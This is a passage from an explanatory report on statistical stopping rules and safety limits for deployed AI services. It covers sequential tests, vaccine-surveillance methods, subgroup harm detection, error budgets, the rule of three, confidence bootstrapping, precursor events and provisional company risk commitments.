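| Sessions so far | Expected injuries at the tolerated rate | Expected injuries at the intolerable rate | Pause at | Clear at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 | Not yet possible |
| 1 million | 1 | 3 | 5 | Not yet possible |
| 2 million | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 or fewer |
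| 5 million | 5 | 15 | 12 | 7 or fewer |
| 10 million | 10 | 30 | 21 | 16 or fewer |

If no injuries occur, the company can clear the service after about 1.13 million sessions. It reaches a decision after about 1.8 million sessions on average if the true rate is three injuries per million sessions, and after about 2.2 million if the rate is one per million.

With these settings, Wald's procedure would reach a decision after about three million sessions on average, even for a service at 1.82 injuries per million, the rate at which a decision takes longest. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* therefore overstates the difficulty when it objects that the procedure may never end if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. At that rate, however, the decision would be close to a coin toss, with a pause about 44% of the time.

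The counts depend on the settings the company enters. The first row of the next table repeats the example, and each other row changes one or two settings.

| Tolerated and intolerable rates per million | False alarm and missed harm | Pause at 1 million sessions | Pause at 5 million sessions | Sessions without injury needed to clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 5% and 10% | 5 | 12 | 1.13 million |
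| 1 and 2 | 5% and 10% | 6 | 12 | 2.25 million |
| 1 and 5 | 5% and 10% | 5 | 15 | 0.56 million |
| 1 and 3 | 1% and 10% | 6 | 14 | 1.15 million |
| 1 and 3 | 20% and 5% | 4 | 11 | 1.39 million |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 5% and 10% | 3 | 4 | 11.3 million |

The number of injuries that justifies a pause depends much more on the tolerated rate than on the error rates, which change it by only one or two. If the company tolerates only one injury in ten million sessions, three cases in the first million justify a pause. For the same reason, American health agencies could reasonably pause the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in 2021 over six cases of a rare clotting disorder. Showing that a service meets this limit takes ten times as much use, because a harm that rare would usually not appear in the first million sessions anyway.

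### Vaccine surveillance and the one-sided test

*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* identifies two weaknesses in Wald's test for monitoring drugs. Investigators have to specify in advance how large the excess risk is, although they don't know its size. They also have to know the normal rate of the illness.

The maximized sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), developed for American vaccine surveillance, removes the first requirement. Instead of comparing the tolerated rate with one fixed alternative, it uses whichever higher rate fits the data best. If μ is the number of cases expected at the tolerated rate and c is the number observed, the logarithm of the ratio is

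(μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

whenever c exceeds μ. Investigators declare a signal when this figure reaches a critical value. They choose the maximum length of surveillance in advance, and the critical value rises with it because a longer watch gives chance more opportunities. The test is one-sided, so a low count never clears the product early. Surveillance just continues to the planned end.

*Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact critical values. If the company tolerates one injury per million sessions, monitors five million sessions, and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value is 3.30. After one million sessions, four injuries give a test statistic of 2.55 and five give 4.05, so the company would pause at five. After five million, it would pause at 12. These counts match those from Wald's test,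 but the company no longer has to specify an intolerable rate.

Their results also show how many people a bad system harms before the signal. The next table assumes monitoring for up to 200 million sessions, enough to detect each listed excess almost always. The last column is the average number of sessions multiplied by the true rate.

| True rate, as a multiple of the tolerated one | Average sessions before the signal | People injured by then |
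|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33 million | 50 |
| 2 | 9.6 million | 19 |
| 3 | 3 million | 9 |
| 4 | 1.6 million | 6 |
| 10 | 0.3 million | 3 |

A pause might follow three injuries or fifty, depending on how dangerous the system is. Fifty injuries does not necessarily mean the rule failed, because the tolerated rate would have allowed 33 of them.

A single injury in roughly the first 14,000 sessions would also set off the five-million-session version. Safety officials are reluctant to act on one case, so some have added an informal rule that a signal needs two or three. Kulldorff and Silva show that building the minimum into the test works better. Ruling out very early signals leaves more of the 5% allowance for later, which lowers the critical value. For a product with twice the tolerated rate of harm, monitored over 20 million sessions, requiring three cases raises the chance of detection from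 92.1% to 93.6% and cuts the average wait for a signal from 6.96 million sessions to 6.62 million. They consider any minimum from three to six reasonable.

They also explain why a rule for a product on sale should differ from a rule for a trial. A trial's designers want few participants, and a slightly late signal affects only those in the trial. Once a vaccine is in general use, prolonging surveillance is cheap, but most exposed people are outside the surveillance system, and many of them can be injured if a signal comes a few weeks late. The same is true of an AI service that learns of injuries from only a sample of its users.

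### What a signal leaves open

Sequential tests control errors due to chance, but they don't correct a wrong baseline. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial run of America's weekly monitoring on two whooping-cough vaccines. Earlier studies had suggested that the newer vaccine was less likely to cause seizures, but the first analysis suggested the reverse. The investigators then found that recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because hospitals and clinics were collecting more data. A chatbot company that made it easier to report injuries would see a similar increase in reports even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

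One way to check the baseline is to run the test on outcomes the product cannot have caused. If users of the health chatbot also appear to suffer more sports injuries than the baseline predicts, the baseline is probably wrong.

Staff may also investigate a reported injury and decide that it was unrelated to the chatbot. According to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, adding cases that were missed at an earlier look doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, but counting cases that are later ruled out can. A company that pauses on unconfirmed reports therefore has to either require more reports before pausing or accept more false alarms.

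*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine-safety studies of this kind, most of which used some form of MaxSPRT. Two-thirds of the 18 stopped at signal detection and did not report a more rigorous follow-up investigation. A signal is a good reason for a pause, which a company can reverse if an investigation finds an innocent explanation. Permanently withdrawing a useful system should require more evidence.

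### Tests that stay valid at every look

MaxSPRT still requires a planned end. Newer methods drop that requirement by using an "e-value", which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as a gambler's winnings. The gambler bets against the claim that the system is tolerable, in a game that is fair if the claim is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the claim.

For the service that tolerates one injury per million, the ratio from Wald's test can serve as the gambler's wealth. He starts with £1, triples his money at each injury and slowly loses money between injuries. After a million sessions, he has about £11 with four injuries and about £33 with five. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) sets out Ville's inequality, under which his wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20 if the system is tolerable. The company can therefore check as often as it likes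 and pause at £20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this amounts to Wald's test without the lower line. The upper line changes only slightly, to 2.73 + 1.82E, and it still takes five harms at one million sessions, or 12 at five million, to justify a pause.

Removing the lower line suits AI systems because developers keep changing them, and a clean record may not apply to the next version. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other things that may drift after release, including users' prompts, the tools a model can call and the policy on what it refuses. But keeping the old record in the count can delay the detection of a new fault. Suppose a service runs for ten million sessions at the tolerated rate, with ten injuries, and an update then triples the rate.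 If the company continued the old count, it would reach the pausing line after about nine million more sessions, in which 28 people would be injured. If it restarted the count at the update, it would reach the line after about 2.3 million sessions and seven injuries.

Restarting also has a drawback, because each new test can raise a false alarm. If every test had the full 5% chance of a false alarm that it is allowed, a service that never exceeded the tolerated rate would have a better than even chance of a needless pause after 14 updates. For language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proposes testing a single claim over the whole deployment, that every version stays within its permitted error rate. The operator may change the system as often as it likes if it meets three conditions that others can audit afterwards, and the limit on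 false alarms covers the whole deployment.

### The harm done while nobody acts

All these rules assume that the company knows about an injury when it happens and can stop the service at once. Suppose the service has one million sessions a day and a fault causes ten injuries per million sessions. If the pause takes effect 16 days after an injury, 160 people are injured in the meantime.

The stopping rule accounts for few of the injuries that occur before a pause. At ten injuries per million, the count would reach the threshold in Wald's sequential test after three or four injuries, or about eight hours of use. A rule that waited for three more injuries to be surer of the evidence would add three victims, while each day of delay in handling complaints adds ten. A company with a slow complaints process would therefore protect more people by speeding it up than by adjusting its stopping rule.

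Part of the delay comes after the evidence is available. *Early signal detection of adverse events following influenza vaccination* reviewed two safety alerts in Victoria, Australia, one for fever and one for allergic reactions. A simple comparison of how often each vaccine appeared in reports could have flagged the problems 15 and 11 days before the alerts. The analysts already knew which problems to look for, so officials at the time might not have acted that early.

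Reporting delays can also make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose the same service has a true rate of three injuries per million sessions, and each report takes ten days to arrive. After 15 days there have been 15 million sessions, but the company knows only about the 15 or so injuries from the first five million. Fifteen cases are above the pausing line for five million sessions but below the clearing line for 15 million, so if the company counts all 15 million, it declares an intolerable system safe. Kulldorff and Silva avoid this error by dating each case from when the patient received the drug and waiting for the period of risk to pass before using the count.

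### When the treatment harms only a minority

An average can also hide harm that affects only some users. In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with 2,000 participants and a treatment that harmed a minority and had no effect on anyone else. Each trial had one interim check, halfway through, that used an O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundary. When the treatment harmed 10% of participants, the boundary stopped fewer than 20% of trials, even if the harm to each affected participant was large.

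The cause is that averaging over all participants dilutes the harm to the minority. In the most harmful version, the treatment worsened the minority's outcomes by one standard deviation, which is only a tenth of a standard deviation when averaged over everyone. At the halfway look, the test statistic would average about 1.6, below the boundary of 2.37. If the test included only the 100 or so harmed participants, the statistic would average about 5. If a treatment helps half the participants and harms the other half equally, the average effect is zero, and the trial will nearly always run to the end.

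If investigators knew who was at risk, they could run the stopping test on that group alone. Usually they don't. The remedy proposed by Adam and colleagues, which they call CLASH, works in two stages:

1. A machine-learning model estimates the treatment's effect on each participant from traits such as age or location, using only other people's outcomes. It converts the estimate into a probability that the treatment harms that participant.
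2. The investigators run their usual stopping test, but weight each participant by this probability, so that people who are probably unharmed hardly count.

Leaving out the participant's own outcome prevents a run of bad luck from looking like a vulnerable group. In simulations with a harmed minority of 12.5%, CLASH stopped trials more often than the ordinary tests. When the harm was large, it performed as well as a test run with the minority already identified, and it did not stop harmless trials more often.

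The researchers also applied CLASH to a technology company's experiment, in which about half of 500,000 users received a software update. The update made the product clearly worse in one of eight regions and better in two. The ordinary test would have stopped the experiment after 60,000 users. CLASH would have stopped it after 40,000, as would a test confined to the worst region. When the researchers shuffled the order of the users 1,000 times, CLASH matched that regional test 63% of the time.

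CLASH has trouble with very small trials and with trials that record hundreds of traits, and its guarantees hold only for large samples. It also needs a randomly chosen comparison group. An AI developer can create one by giving an update to a random half of its users, but may have none for a service that everyone already uses. CLASH also can't identify a vulnerable group by traits that the trial didn't record, and a chatbot company may know very little about its users.

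The same problem affects counts of injuries. If a tenth of the chatbot's sessions carry a risk of 5.5 injuries per million and the rest 0.5, the overall rate is the tolerated one per million. Testing each group separately would eventually reveal the difference, but 20 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. To keep the total chance near 5%, the company could allow each test a 0.25% chance. It would then pause the service for a group after eight injuries in that group's first million sessions, instead of five.

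Statisticians have looked for more efficient methods. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) presents a way to share information between the tests for different groups as the data come in. *Maximized sequential probability ratio test regression* (Silva, Montalban and de Oliveira, 2025) extends MaxSPRT to risks that vary with recorded traits.

Identifying the harmed group also allows a narrower response. Adam and colleagues suggest that investigators might stop the experiment for everyone if the harm is as serious as death, and only for the harmed group if it is mild. If children face most of the risk from a chatbot's advice on doses, the company could block those questions for children and keep the service running for adults, provided it can tell which users are children.

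### Error budgets

Software companies already have a stopping rule, based on an "error budget", for failures that are usually less serious than injuries. The budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* attributes its premise, that "100% is the wrong reliability target" for almost anything, to the founder of Google's reliability engineering team.

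*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's sample policy for a mobile game. If the game must answer 99.9% of requests correctly and receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 errors. Once the team exceeds the budget, it halts all changes and releases, except urgent repairs and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause. Any dispute about the calculation goes to the chief technology officer.

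The policy halts new releases but leaves the game running. This works for outages because, according to Thurgood, changes cause about 70% of them, so a freeze removes the main source of new failures. If a chatbot's current version is injuring people, a freeze would keep that version in use, so the company would have to pause the chatbot or go back to an earlier version.

Outages also produce enough errors for a simple count to be informative. If errors were independent, a game running 20% below its allowance of 1,000 errors in four weeks would average 800 and would practically never exceed 1,000 by chance. The smaller chatbot's threshold allows four injuries in four weeks. If the chatbot ran 20% below that threshold, it would average 3.2 injuries but would still exceed four in 22% of four-week periods. An injury budget therefore needs a sequential test, or something like it, to distinguish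 chance from an unsafe system.

The deeper objection is that an error budget lets a team treat its unused allowance as permission to take more risk. In Google Cloud's hypothetical example, a service uses half its budget on background errors, and its engineers treat this as normal. A team with budget left can release riskier features, which does little harm if a player has to reload a game. But it would be wrong to release a riskier chatbot because only one person had been injured this month and the budget allowed three more. The ALARP rule forbids that reasoning, even when the total is well below the limit.

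## Setting a limit before the harm can be measured

Stopping rules need harms that someone can count. A company often has to set its limit before anyone has been injured, or before anyone can tell which injuries the system caused. David Collingridge described the general problem with new technologies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). By the time people know a technology's effects, changing it has become slow and expensive.

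*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control over time because people and institutions adjust to it, and those with an interest in keeping it obstruct attempts to restrict it. For example, a clinic that closed its telephone line because patients had the health-advice chatbot would have an interest in keeping the chatbot. A regulator that waits for a reliable injury count may therefore be unable to act on it by then.

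An early limit has to rest on some other evidence. Which evidence will do depends on why nobody can measure the harm.

| Problem | Example | Why a count of zero may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is rare | A wrong dose kills a patient | There have been too few sessions for a death to be likely |
| The harm is slow | A tutoring chatbot weakens pupils' writing | The pupils have not sat their examination yet |
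| People don't report it | A patient recovers at home and tells nobody | The company hears about only some injuries |
| Nobody can attribute it | A user in despair harms himself | Nobody knows what he would have done without the chatbot |

### Rare harms and the rule of three

Suppose that a service has run for n sessions without a serious injury. If each session has a probability p of causing one, and sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

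(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if n trials pass without an event, we can be 95% confident that the event's rate is below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce no events in n trials less than 5% of the time.

The health-advice chatbot's threshold is five serious injuries per million sessions. The company would need 600,000 sessions without a serious injury to show that the chatbot meets it, which would take three weeks at 200,000 sessions a week. If one serious injury in 50 is fatal, the matching limit for deaths is 0.1 per million sessions. Showing that the chatbot meets that limit would take 30 million sessions without a death, or almost three years. The company would need 300 million years of safe operation to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 100 million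 a year for an accident.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate per mile) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar test for injuries would take only 3.9 million miles.

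The 275 million miles is a minimum. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Cars ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet, with about 96 deaths.

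Even at the lower standard of 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for vehicle components, the cars would still need to drive 64 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before release. They recommend that developers find other methods of demonstrating it and that regulators design rules to change with the technology.

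### Slow and unreported harms

The rule of three assumes that any harm has already appeared and that someone has recorded it. The tutoring chatbot grew from 10,000 to 160,000 pupils in the two years before any harm could show. If none of the original 10,000 turned out to be harmed, the rule would give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, so as many as 48 of the 160,000 current pupils could still be harmed. A company that counted all 160,000 as unharmed would calculate an upper bound of three pupils.

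Missing reports have a similar effect. If the company learns of only one injury in ten, 600,000 sessions without a report show only that the injury rate is below 50 per million, ten times the threshold. The company could correct for this by contacting a random sample of users to estimate what share of injuries people report.

An incomplete human baseline can also make an AI system look more dangerous than people when it is safer. Kalra and Paddock give human drivers a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 103 when unreported injuries are included. A self-driving fleet that recorded every injury and had 90 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers if compared with the reported rate, even though it was below the corrected one.

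### Using what engineers already know

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian inference takes into account what engineers learned before the first session, such as the results of testing an emergency brake. An assessor begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rate of harm, and updates it as evidence arrives. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and the result depends heavily on the prior when there have been few or no failures.

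*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example that she is 90% confident the failure rate is below an engineering target. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that this method can shrink the test from 275 million miles to 69 million. The assessor has to begin 90% confident that the cars are 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, she assigns the remaining 10% to the cars being only just more dangerous than human drivers, because such cars are the hardest to tell apart from safe ones. She starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are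 safe enough and needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The clean record therefore only has to roughly double her odds, which takes 69 million miles without a death.

Most of the assurance in this example comes from the prior, which may be wrong. Strigini (2025) gives a simple calculation. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but it could fail once in 100 if they are mistaken. The overall risk is then

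90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 1,000,

and almost all of it comes from the chance that the engineers are mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, mention the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which the assessment before operation turned out to be badly wrong.

### Confidence bootstrapping

A company that can't prove a system safe for its whole lifetime may still be able to justify running it for another month. Bishop and colleagues (2022) calculate how much longer an accident-free record justifies running a system before the chance of an accident becomes too high. Each safe stage justifies another limited stage, a process they call confidence bootstrapping.

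In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability P that the system has no dangerous design fault at all, in which case it will never cause this kind of accident. If it does have a fault, let x be the chance that the fault would have stayed hidden during the operation so far. The chance of no accident during k times as much further operation is then

(P + (1 − P) × x^(k+1)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x).

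Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that makes this chance smallest. With P at 92% and k at 5, that value is about 0.7. A fault with this value would probably have escaped notice so far but would probably cause an accident soon. Even so, one year of safe operation gives a 95% chance of five more without an accident.

The table gives the results for 95% confidence. The last column applies to a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month, which uses up its allowance faster.

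| Prior confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further calendar time for a growing fleet, as a multiple of past time |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 90% | 3 | 1 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Bishop and colleagues apply this to automated vehicles in a restricted place such as a mine. In their example, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. At a prior confidence of 92%, that record supports another 600 vehicle-months, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, they last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, its margin never falls below about 15 months. The company can therefore choose how fast to expand according to how much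 warning it wants.

The calculation requires several things to be true:

- The system and the way people use it stay the same.
- Past trips resemble future ones, so a summer trial says little about winter.
- Accidents on different trips are independent, at least approximately.
- The assessor has good grounds for her prior confidence.

The model also requires an accident-free record. Under this model, a single accident removes all confidence in the system because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe vehicle should have no accidents, but not for a large fleet, which will eventually have some even if it is safe enough.

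They think a high prior is plausible for vehicles in controlled places, where a simple safety monitor can stop the vehicle and engineers can check the monitor thoroughly. For cars on public roads, they use the weaker assumption that the accident rate is very low, which gives nearly the same answer for a short time. In their example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence in the next stage. One car driven safely for a month then justifies three cars for the following month. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months, at 10,000 kilometres a month.

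Even when software is expensive and carefully checked, high initial confidence in it can be misplaced. Bishop and colleagues point out that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that if a sceptical assessor doubts that tests are independent, her confidence can rise with a clean record at first, then peak and fall towards zero. An unsafe system can also run for a long time without failing if conditions are easy, and a very long clean record may fit that explanation better than it fits a safe system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) identifies an exception. If the assessor begins with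 some confidence that the system has no faults at all, as she might for a simple nuclear protection system, a clean record cannot undermine her confidence, though it may never make her certain.

Evidence from one setting can count partly towards another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts out 80% confident, and seeing 200 driving scenarios without a failure in a new setting raises her confidence to 84.4%. Another 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it to 89.9%, but more of these would add little. The result also depends on how confident she is that the new setting is no harder than the old one. A developer moving a chatbot from office work to medical advice could not easily defend that assumption.

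Bootstrapping suits some AI harms better than others. A chatbot that answers questions about doses will make mistakes, so nobody could claim to be 92% sure that it has no dangerous fault. The method better suits a harm that the developer expects never to happen, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, but people disagree most about the prior in these cases. For someone who starts out 50% sure that there is no dangerous fault, a year of safe use justifies about ten more weeks at a 5% risk of catastrophe. At a 1% risk, a year justifies about two more weeks, even with a prior of 53%.

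### When the records are poor

All these calculations rely on good records of what the system did. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that can fail by braking when it doesn't need to or by not braking when it should. The paper examines what happens if the log records each failure but not its type.

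Ignoring the type of failure makes no difference until a failure occurs. In one example, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who ignores it would require roughly a thousandth as many, and so would clear the monitor far too early.

Sometimes no amount of further success can make up for a failure. If assessors cannot rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail to brake, the most sceptical of them will treat one such failure as conclusive evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The log that omits the type of failure lacks this evidence, so applying the conservative method to it gives an answer that only looks cautious.

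Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who doesn't know the types of failure work through every possible combination and use the worst result. Their figures are illustrations, and their model excludes failures that the log misses or labels wrongly, which would probably be common for a chatbot. But a company could easily avoid the specific gap they identify by recording whether the chatbot falsely reassured a patient or needlessly alarmed her, rather than just logging an "unsafe answer".

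### What a rate of suicidal conversations can't tell us

Even when the events are common and the company detects many of them, it sometimes can't tell how much harm its product does. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

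The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI says these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figure significantly, and that it has to accept some false positives to find most of the real cases. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a rate of 0.1% even if nobody were suicidal.

Even a perfect figure for the share of ChatGPT users showing signs of suicidal planning would not measure ChatGPT's effect on them. Suppose that, without the chatbot, 1,000 users would attempt suicide in the following month. If the chatbot dissuades 100 of them but leads 50 other people to attempt suicide, there will be 950 attempts. If it dissuades 50 and leads 100 others to attempt suicide, there will be 1,050. The share of users showing signs of suicidal planning could be 0.15% in both cases. It could also rise because people in despair had come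 to trust the chatbot, whether or not it helped them.

OpenAI also estimates that its safeguards and an updated model reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its standards for these conversations by 65%. This is closer to a measure of harm because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour, but it doesn't measure what users did afterwards. Clinicians who rated responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The reduction is good evidence that the model changed as OpenAI intended, but weaker evidence that fewer people were harmed.

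A randomised trial could measure the effect. The company could first give a new safeguard to a random half of consenting users, and independent researchers could then compare hospital treatment for self-harm in the two groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the safeguard. The trial would need its own stopping rule to give everyone the safeguard as soon as the evidence clearly favoured it.

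Such a trial would have to be large. If one person in 1,000 received hospital treatment during the study, the researchers would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that halved this rate. To detect a 10% reduction, they would need about 1.5 million in each group.

This trial compares two versions of the chatbot, so it can't show whether the chatbot as a whole does more harm than good. To test that, researchers would need a group of people who don't use it. They could offer a random half of the group free access, then compare everyone in that half, including those who didn't accept, with the other half. Collingridge's dilemma applies here too, because this study is easiest while few people use the chatbot.

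### Near misses and precursor events

A company that can't count harms may be able to count a more frequent event that tends to accompany them, such as near misses. Suppose users of the health-advice chatbot notice 100 dangerous doses before taking them for every one that injures somebody. At 200,000 sessions a week, a fault that doubled both numbers would raise average weekly injuries from one to two, which the company could easily mistake for chance, but it would also raise near misses from 100 to 200, too large an increase to attribute to chance.

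Near misses track harm only if the ratio between them stays roughly constant. If users came to trust the chatbot and noticed 95 instead of 100 of the same 101 dangerous doses, near misses would fall by 5% while injuries rose from one to six. A company that watched only near misses would conclude that the chatbot was getting safer.

Self-driving companies count disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but not a suitable basis for safety claims. The number could fall because the cars improved, they moved to easier roads, or drivers became slower to intervene. It is also hard to tell whether an intervention prevented harm. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have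 happened without it.

Precursor events are failures at the steps leading up to a harm. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how engineers can use them to update a risk estimate during operation. The engineers start with a model of how an accident happens and of the barriers meant to prevent it. They then count how often each barrier works when needed, revise their estimate of its reliability, and recalculate the risk of an accident.

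For the chatbot, suppose that 1,000 sessions in a million produce a wrong dose, that a filter misses 5% of these, and that one in ten of the missed doses seriously injures someone. The result is

1,000 × 5% × 10% = 5 serious injuries per million sessions.

If an update causes the filter to miss 20%, the expected rate rises to 20 per million. The company could find this within days by checking a sample of answers, and pause the chatbot before many people are hurt.

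The risk model has to include every important route to harm. This one covers only wrong doses, so it would miss a chatbot that told a stroke patient to stay at home. The steps must also be independent, or the engineers must know how they are related. If the filter is a copy of the model that wrote the answer, the two will often fail on the same questions, and a test of the filter on ordinary errors will underestimate how often it fails.

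### Capability thresholds and caps on exposure

A limit based on precursor events takes effect only after some failures in use. Capability thresholds, which trigger protections when a model gains a dangerous ability, work before anything has gone wrong. They track harm only if tests reveal what a model can do and the ability is one that would-be attackers lack. A threshold for laboratory instructions will produce a false alarm if a shortage of materials is holding attackers back. It will miss harm if they need help buying equipment and the test doesn't cover that.

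Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described how much someone would need to know to get such a threshold right. For biological and chemical weapons, this includes which steps AI could help with, how much it could help, and for which weapons and kinds of attacker. He wrote that there were no past AI-assisted attacks to study and no statistics from which to estimate their frequency. He also feared that it might be impossible to get solid answers until clearly dangerous systems already existed, an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

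A cap on exposure requires less knowledge because it limits the damage even if the rate of harm is unknown. After 600,000 sessions without an injury, the rule of three gives an upper bound of five injuries per million sessions. If the company wants to expect no more than three injuries in the next stage even at that rate, it can allow another 600,000 sessions. If those also produce no injuries, the upper bound falls to 2.5 per million and the following stage can have 1.2 million sessions. The company can therefore double its total use after each injury-free stage, as long as it waits for slow harms and late reports to appear before moving on.

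The cap works only if harm grows with whatever the company is limiting. A cap on sessions would do little to limit harm from an AI agent, because one session can last several days and include thousands of actions, unlike a question about a headache. When used for harms to users, a cap also leaves fewer people dependent on the system, which the other substitutes don't do, so the company can still withdraw it without much disruption.

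### Provisional limits and who gets to change them

A company can also set a limit it knows to be imperfect and promise to revise it. Karnofsky argues for doing this quickly. He thinks it likely that mature risk management for AI could take decades, as it did in other industries. He thinks halting AI development until then is unrealistic, and that developing AI without any rules in the meantime could mean tolerating high risk. He therefore recommends that companies develop risk rules as they develop products, releasing an early version and improving it with experience.

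Karnofsky's main examples are "if-then commitments", in which a company promises specific protections if its models gain specific abilities. The early versions were openly tentative. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, and OpenAI described its estimates of risk levels as "speculative". Karnofsky argues that the realistic alternative at the time was hardly any risk management, not rigorous commitments. He suggests that critics should focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they listed as open.

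Karnofsky makes a strong case against waiting to set a limit. A rough limit gives a company something to test, and a team that has to apply it will soon discover that nobody has defined a serious injury. However, he doesn't address the worry that companies will loosen a provisional limit as they approach it. Once the limit threatens to stop a profitable product, the company has a strong motive to find fault with it and can justify changing it because it was always provisional. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that benefit from this flexibility.

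The direction of a company's revisions is a better sign than their number of whether it is learning or giving way to pressure. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic made its policy more flexible after trying to apply it, and the company then revised its commitment to pause in 2026. Either change could reflect experience, commercial pressure or both. Over a series of revisions, though, new evidence should tighten a limit about as often as it loosens it if the original limit was an honest best guess. The chance of five loosenings in a row would then be about 1 in 32. Several loosenings would be less suspicious if the company deliberately started with a very strict limit, but it should have disclosed that at the start.

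The timing of a change to the limit also matters. Suppose the chatbot company sets its limit at five injuries per million sessions and promises to review it in six months. At that review, it might raise the limit to seven because a better study has found that the old telephone line caused more injuries than anyone knew. Outsiders can check that study. But they have good reason to doubt the company's explanation if it raises the limit to seven in the fourth month, a week after its own rate reached 5.2.

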